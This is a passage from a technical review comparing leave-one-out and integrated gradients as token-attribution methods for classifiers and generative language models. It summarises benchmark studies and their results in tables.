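Another way to get a known answer is to join pieces of text with different labels. If a classifier assigns the joined text to the class "electronics", the word that most supports that class should come from a piece about electronics. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) introduced this test for text in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* and ran both leave-one-out and integrated gradients on it. They shuffled sentences from Yelp reviews or newsgroup posts and joined ten at a time.

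Their second test uses unmodified text. A network reads the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the most important word should be the subject, "link".

The table shows how often the top-ranked word was in the right place, averaged over five kinds of network for the mixtures and four for the verbs. The verb column covers only correct predictions. None of the networks was a transformer.

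| Method | Mixed reviews | Mixed newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, zero embedding | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Leave-one-out, deletion | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Deleting seven words at a time | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients, sum | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Averaged gradients, L2 norm | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Random | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

When both methods used zero embeddings, integrated gradients did clearly better than leave-one-out on reviews, and the two did about equally well elsewhere. Deleting seven words at a time improved results on the mixtures, probably because ten sentences often repeat their clues, but worsened them on the verbs, where a single word usually determines the answer.

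The L2 norm did badly here, although it was the better choice in the shortcut test. The mixtures contain evidence for other classes, which an absolute score cannot distinguish from evidence for the predicted class. In the shortcut test, no such evidence competes with the planted shortcut, so an absolute score is enough to find it.

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to transformers. Its mosaics contain two or four texts, half of them from a target class, and use only texts that the classifier labels correctly when shown alone. Positive scores should fall on texts from the target class and negative scores on the others. The TextFocus score is the share of total absolute importance that falls in the right place, after dividing each text's scores by its length. Suppose that, after this division, the scores total +6 and −1 on the target text and +1 and −2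 on the other. Then 8 of the 10 points are in the right place, and the TextFocus score is 80%. Random scores average about 50%.

They compared six methods on three DistilBERT classifiers. Leave-one-out was not among them.

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |

The other four methods (the simple gradient, input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, a relative of integrated gradients that adds noise) scored close to 0.5. Mariotti and colleagues call integrated gradients the best overall for faithfulness and computing needs, but it clearly beat LIME only on tweets, by 9.8 points. It led by 1.6 points on short reviews and trailed by 2.2 on long ones. The team chose the unknown-word token as the baseline for integrated gradients because it scored best among five candidates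 on the same test, which may have given the method a small advantage over LIME.

The simple gradient's poor result is consistent with its success with shortcuts. TextFocus needs signed scores, so the study averaged each word's gradient values, a method that also failed in the shortcut test.

Mosaics rest on the assumption that the model uses each text as evidence for that text's own class. A positive review may criticise the acting, and a faithful score for those words would then count as an error. Two checks offer some support for the design. A classifier with random weights scored 0.51, compared with 0.91 for the trained one, and swapping the order of the texts changed little. Still, the classifiers were not trained on reviews joined together, so the test avoids missing words but introduces another kind of unusual input.

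### Words fixed by grammar, and networks built by hand

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) wrote each sentence in a female, a male and a non-binary version. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". A classifier has to identify the version, and only the gendered words differ. Each method is scored by the share of total importance it assigns to those words. Integrated gradients scored best on every version of BERT in the study, which did not test any occlusion method.

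However, a ranking that ignored the model did better than all the explanation methods. It scored words by how closely they varied with the label across the data set. The test therefore rewards finding words that carry information about the label, whether or not the model uses them. Wilming and colleagues say this is what they set out to measure. Their score also doesn't require a method to highlight both "She" and "her", so it allows for a model that uses "She" and ignores "her".

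Setting a network's weights by hand removes this doubt. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) built LSTMs that solve small puzzles perfectly and tested five methods on them, including leave-one-out and integrated gradients. One network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients both correctly gave the two letters scores with opposite signs, but leave-one-out gave smaller scores to the rarer letter, even though the network counts every letter equally.

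Another puzzle is to detect certain pairs of letters, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. In "aacb", both a's and the "b" are relevant, but the "c" is not. Hao solved this puzzle with two different networks, and every method went wrong on at least one of the puzzles. The scores from integrated gradients could also differ noticeably between nearly identical networks. The axiom of implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it covers only networks that agree on every numerical input. Two networks can agree on all actual strings and still respond differently to the half-strength letters along the path.

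### Comparing scores across translations

The test by Zaman and Belinkov has no known answer, but it also avoids removing words. It asks whether a method treats a sentence and its translation alike:

1. Score the words of an English sentence and of its translation, using the same multilingual classifier.
2. Match the words with an alignment program. "8pm", for instance, matches the German "20 Uhr".
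3. Add up the scores of the foreign words matched to each English word.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

They used two multilingual models trained on English sentence pairs, along with translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They also ran ordinary removal tests on the same models. "Activation size" in the table is the L2 norm of a token's numbers in one layer of the network.

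| Method | Correlation across translations | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.19 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| Input-times-gradient, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Activation size | 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.321 |

The correlations range widely, but the removal scores are almost the same for every method. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that out-of-distribution inputs add enough noise to removal tests to hide real differences, and that this noise favours methods that also work by removing words. Leave-one-out did come closer to integrated gradients on the removal tests. When the methods explained the model's loss (its error on the correct label) instead of its top answer, leave-one-out overtook the averaged version of integrated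 gradients on comprehensiveness (0.308 against 0.293).

But a method can score well on the translation test by being consistent, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Activation size, in the last row of the table, had the second-highest correlation even though it ignores which answer it is supposed to explain. The large gap between leave-one-out and the L2 version of integrated gradients is also a gap between signed and absolute scores. The gap between the two signed versions is only 0.04.

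### A recent test that includes both methods

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests leave-one-out and integrated gradients on five models that generate text. Each model is given a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, such as one placing the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have taken the answer from the passage, and a good method should rank that word first. Other cases add an irrelevant passage or a second false one, to test whether a method identifies the passage the model used.

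Sun and colleagues found that integrated gradients and attention weights had poor accuracy in most of these settings. They did not say the same of leave-one-out, but the best method was a new one based on selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that determine which tokens to combine. All the methods became less accurate as passages grew longer. With two passages, leave-one-out and integrated gradients both tended to favour the later one, which was nearer the question, regardless of which passage had supplied the answer.

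### How far the results carry

Planted clues are simpler than natural evidence because one or two tokens determine the answer, whereas an ordinary review may contain a dozen words that each shift it a little. Methods that succeeded on the simplest shortcut did not always succeed on a two-token one, so success on the simplest one is little evidence of how a method would divide credit among many weak clues.

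The results may also not carry over to other models, since the ranking of the methods changed so much between BERT and the LSTM. None of these studies used classifiers with masked fine-tuning, so they neither confirm nor contradict leave-one-out's lead on such classifiers. A more direct check would be to plant the same shortcuts in the training data of a RoBERTa classifier with masked fine-tuning and run both methods on it.

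Even that experiment would miss cases like "hot air balloons", where a classifier uses "hot" but could also infer it from "air balloons". Shortcut tokens inserted at random positions are hard to infer from the surrounding text. If researchers instead planted a clue that could be inferred from its context, the context would also predict the label, and they would no longer know whether the classifier relied on the clue or the context. They could avoid this problem by hand-building a network that reads "hot" when the word is present and guesses it from "air balloons" only when "hot" is masked.

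## Evidence from language models that generate text

Most chatbots use decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it. Results for mask-trained classifiers do not directly apply to these models. Ordinary training gives a decoder-only model no mask token, so leave-one-out has to delete a word or replace it with something unfamiliar. Integrated gradients has the same problem with its baseline, because the model never learned to treat any input as missing information.

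These models also produce many outputs to explain. A 100-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt has 100,000 possible scores, since each answer token may depend on different parts of the prompt. Once the answer exists, a single run gives the probability of every token in it, so leave-one-out can compute all of these scores with 1,001 runs. Each backward pass gives the gradient of only one number, so integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 forward passes but 5,000 backward passes to compute separate scores for each answer token. If one set of scores for the whole answer is enough, researchers can apply the method to the sum of the answer tokens' log-probabilities, which takes 50 backward passes.

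### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared both methods on Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model from Google. They used versions fine-tuned for each task and a general version trained to follow instructions. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of short and long film reviews and to sort news into four topics. Their test rewrites the important words instead of removing them:

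1. Train a second language model, the editor, on texts with 5% to 50% of their tokens masked. It learns to restore each text when given its label.
2. Score the tokens of a new text and mask the top 10%.
3. Give the editor this masked text with the label that Gemma considered second most likely, and let it fill the gaps.
4. Run Gemma on the edited text. If its answer has not changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

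A more faithful ranking should let the editor change Gemma's answer by rewriting fewer words. Gemma never receives a mask. The table shows the percentage of tokens masked, averaged across 200 texts per task and three editors. Lower is better, and a text counts as 50% if the answer never changed.

| Ranking | Fine-tuned, short reviews | Fine-tuned, long reviews | Fine-tuned, news | General, short reviews | General, long reviews | General, news |
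|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Input-times-gradient | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

On the fine-tuned models, leave-one-out beat integrated gradients with every editor on every task, and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. On the general model, leave-one-out beat integrated gradients in seven of the nine combinations of task and editor, mostly by small margins. No method reliably beat a random ranking on news.

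Both methods represented a missing word with a zero embedding, while the test used fluent text. Leave-one-out's lead therefore can't come from hiding words the same way the test did.

However, the version of integrated gradients in this study may have been unusually weak. It used only five steps, and its scores were normalized in a way that can change the ranking of words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed contrastive scores, which explain why the model chose one label over another. For leave-one-out, they subtracted the second label's scores from the first's. For integrated gradients, they divided each label's scores by their L2 norm before subtracting. Suppose two words score 4 and 1 for the chosen label, and 2 and 0 for the alternative. Plain subtraction gives 2 and 1, so the first word ranks higher. Dividing first gives −0.03 and 0.24, so the second word ranks higher. They did the same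 for KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and it too performed about the same as random on the fine-tuned models.

The study also measured how unusual different removals made the short reviews. It counted a text as out-of-distribution if Gemma found it less likely than 99% of the original reviews. When the general model read texts without the words that leave-one-out had ranked highest, the share of such texts was:

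| Change to the top words | Out-of-distribution texts |
|---|---|
| Editor rewrites them | 1% to 11% |
| Deletion | 33% |
| Blocking attention to them | 63% |
| Mask token | 93% |
| Unknown-word token | 97% |

For the fine-tuned model, the share was below 3% with every kind of change. This doesn't prove that the model had learned to handle masks. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that fine-tuning can weaken the general language ability that a model needs to detect unusual text, so their check may have become less sensitive.

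The only other comparison of both methods on text-generating models, by Sun and colleagues, also found integrated gradients inaccurate in most settings.

### Integrated gradients against newer methods

Several studies from 2026 test integrated gradients, but not leave-one-out, on decoder-only models. Each introduces its own method and compares it with integrated gradients, so the results may understate how well integrated gradients could perform with careful tuning.

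*Jacobian Scopes* covers six models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The two tasks are predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German to English. The test replaces the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measures the average fall in the log-probability of the correct token.

Integrated gradients, with 20 steps, beat a random ranking in all 12 combinations of model and task. But it did worse than input-times-gradient in seven of them, tied in two and did better in three, two of them by only 0.01. The largest gap between the two methods was on the last-words task with Gemma-3 1B, where the log-probability fell by 0.69 for integrated gradients, 1.56 for input-times-gradient and 0.42 for the random ranking. On mask-trained classifiers, the extra steps had clearly helped.

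Two of the paper's new methods, Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope, did best in most settings, although their scores don't depend on which token is being explained. Fisher Scope measures how much a small change to a word's embedding can shift the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The paper infers that the words that matter to the whole prediction are also the ones that matter to the correct token. Zeroing some words may instead disrupt the model generally, in which case a method would score well by finding those words, whatever the output.

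Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, found a larger benefit from the path. Their own method starts from the direction inside the model that represents the correct token and passes it backwards through a simplified, linear version of each layer. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing either the top tokens or everything except the top tokens. The table shows the correct token's probability when only the top tokens are kept minus its probability when they are zeroed, in percentage points, summarised over different numbers of top tokens, so higher values are better.

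| Ranking | Completing facts | Answering from a passage | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Input-times-gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Simple gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Here integrated gradients was clearly the best of the gradient-based methods, though average attention weights did better on all three tasks. How much the extra steps help therefore seems to depend on the model and task. Both studies test with zero embeddings, which ordinary training does not teach a model to treat as missing words.

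*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a different flaw in removal tests. Some recent tests keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its importance score, so a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then did better on sufficiency (0.132 against 0.089, where higher is better in this version), though they contain no information about the model.

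To correct this, they raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 average 0.53, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, average 0.7. This changes how much text the test keeps without changing how the words rank.

With this correction, Huang and Chan compared integrated gradients (16 steps) with several other methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, including their own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. On one model, integrated gradients had an average comprehensiveness of 0.864 over five data sets, compared with 0.779 for random scores. On the other model, both averaged 0.499. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520. No method was consistently best on sufficiency, although integrated gradients beat random scores on both models. Most methods beat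 random scores only when the test's target share was above one half, so they were poor at picking out a short list of decisive words.

Datta, Wang and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They studied prompts that teach a task through worked examples and found that integrated gradients reliably captured the influence of individual examples. The method generally gave later examples higher scores, in line with methods that don't use gradients.

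That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because different methods may share the same mistaken preference for later text. Sun and colleagues found that both leave-one-out and integrated gradients favoured the later of two passages even when the earlier one had supplied the answer. A stronger test would check, for each example, whether removing the highest-scoring passage changes the answer most.

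Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, also report that their method outperformed integrated gradients, but they used GPT-4.1's rankings as the correct answers, so their comparison tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Leave-one-out without a mask token

A decoder-only model can supply its own replacements for a missing word. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define the score of a prompt token as

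log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt with that token unknown)

The second term is an average over every token in the vocabulary:

1. Put a candidate token in the position and calculate how likely the model finds it after the earlier part of the prompt.
2. Multiply this by the probability of the rest of the prompt, given the candidate. This step lets words after the gap influence the choice, although the model reads only from left to right.
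3. Rescale the results for all candidates so that they add up to one. These are the weights.
4. Calculate the probability of the original answer with each candidate in place, and take the weighted average.

The method resembles input marginalization but needs no second model such as BERT, and the altered prompts contain only real tokens. Its exact form takes about a million runs to score a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000.

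It also shares the main flaw of input marginalization, because the candidates include the original token. On this scale, a token with weight *q* can score at most log(1/*q*), which is only 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. Consistent with this limit, tokens with scores near zero across eight models and seven prompts were mostly ones the model could easily guess from the rest of the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues treat the exceptions, which were more common in two older models, as a sign of poorly converged training.

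Such scores can be hard to interpret. For example, Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer when asked for the launch date of the Cassini space probe in a prompt beginning with "Passage:". The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model preferred a token that suggested "Sentence". Changing the word to "Sentence" produced a different, clearer answer. This was useful, but it doesn't confirm the score, because a negative score means that the original, muddled answer would be more likely without the token.

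### Making leave-one-out affordable on long contexts

The simplest way to reduce computation is to score larger units, such as sentences. For a document with 3,000 tokens and 150 sentences, leave-one-out takes 3,001 runs if it removes one token at a time, but 151 if it removes one sentence at a time. Removing a sentence also leaves the remaining text grammatical. However, the scores no longer show which words in a sentence mattered. If two sentences state the same fact, both can still score near zero, because removing one leaves the fact in the other.

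AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, adds three shortcuts:

- Reusing calculations: a decoder-only model processes each token using only earlier ones, so removing a sentence doesn't affect anything before it. If the sentences are equally long, this saves about half the work on average, with no loss of accuracy.
- Narrowing the search: the program first removes whole paragraphs, then scores sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, scoring the sentences of the top two takes 30 removals instead of 100. The risk is that two paragraphs containing the same fact both look unimportant, so the search skips them.
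- Using a smaller model: a cheaper model calculates the scores in place of the large one. This works only to the extent that both rely on the same sentences.

Together, the shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster. The resulting scores were approximate, but they were closer to the large model's exact leave-one-out scores than those from earlier methods for scoring parts of a context. Liu and colleagues also report that scoring an answer could take about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. They measured accuracy against exact leave-one-out scores, so this measure doesn't test whether leave-one-out itself is faithful.

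### Steerling-8B, a language model trained on masks

Masked diffusion language models avoid the problem of the missing mask token. During training, a program picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and hides each token with that probability, and the model learns to restore the hidden tokens. It therefore learns to handle texts masked at any rate, as classifiers do with masked fine-tuning. To write text, the model starts from a row of masks and fills them in over several denoising steps.

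Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, applies this idea. It generates text in blocks, and each token can use every other token in its own block but none in later blocks. Its average score on standard benchmarks was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

In their paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement plus validity for a stated kind of change to the model's input or internal numbers. Agreement requires that the scores predict the effect of such changes on the output to within a set tolerance. Validity requires that the model's training included such changes.

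The same scores can therefore be faithful for masking one token but not for masking ten. The prediction must also come from the scores alone, without running the model on the changed input. Leave-one-out already involves running the model with each single token removed, so its scores predict something new only when several tokens are removed together.

According to the paper, the 2024 work on masked fine-tuning, which Andreas Madsen also led, made masked inputs valid for fine-tuned models, and Steerling-8B extends the approach to pretraining. The paper argues that adding such constraints after pretraining gives weaker guarantees, because fine-tuning has to reorganise what the model has already learned.

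There is a mismatch between what the paper defines and what it calculates. It defines a token's importance as the change in the output's logit when a "trained absence baseline" replaces the token, which is leave-one-out with [MASK]. To calculate the scores, however, it uses integrated gradients with the [MASK] embedding as the baseline. Whether the two match depends on a detail that its formula leaves open. The formula moves the scored token from [MASK] to its real embedding but does not specify the other tokens:

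- If the others keep their real embeddings, the exact score equals the leave-one-out score, as in Enguehard's sequential method.
- If all the tokens move together, as in ordinary integrated gradients, the scores can differ from the effects of masking whenever words interact.

Madsen and colleagues also say that the path runs through states that occurred in training, but this is true only of its two ends. A token in training was either masked or present, never halfway between the two embeddings, so validity holds better for leave-one-out than for the points where integrated gradients collects its gradients.

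None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures how well these token scores agree with actual masking. All four concern concepts, the human-readable topics that the model uses as an intermediate step. They measure whether the model detects the right concepts, whether labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and whether each concept is linked to fitting words. The validity of masking is thus well supported for Steerling-8B, but the agreement between its token scores and masking remains an assumption. Researchers could check it by masking each prompt token in turn and comparing the change in the logit with the token's score.

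### Following scores through the denoising steps

A diffusion model settles on its answer gradually, so a word may matter early in the process and not later. In October 2026, Aswal and Hudelot, in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, adapted integrated gradients to track this. Their method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), gives each prompt token a score for every chosen layer and denoising step:

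1. Stop at one denoising step and measure how strongly the model supports the answer it is writing.
2. Record the numbers inside one layer, first with the real prompt and then with every prompt token masked. The partly written answer stays the same.
3. Apply integrated gradients along the straight line from the masked-prompt numbers to the real ones.
4. Add up the contributions at each token's position, and repeat for other layers and steps.

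Completeness means that the scores at one layer and step add up to the effect of the whole prompt on the model's support for its answer, but an individual score may not match the effect of masking that token. Above the first layers, the numbers at a token's position also contain information from other tokens, so a high score there may reflect a neighbouring word.

Aswal and Hudelot studied DiffuGPT-M, a diffusion model adapted from GPT-2, using 64 denoising steps and 12 points on each path. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of facts, ignoring irrelevant ones, to decide which of two categories something belonged to. On the 286 questions it got right, the facts in the correct chain received a larger share of the positive scores than random sets of the same number of facts. This concentration was strongest in the later layers and faded as denoising went on.

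The result is encouraging, but interpreting it this way requires assuming the model reached its correct answers by following the chain. Scores also rose along the chain towards the final fact, which names the answer. A model that mostly matched words in the question and the facts could produce a similar pattern. Aswal and Hudelot describe DLIG as a first check that takes little compute, to use before experiments that directly change the model's internal numbers.
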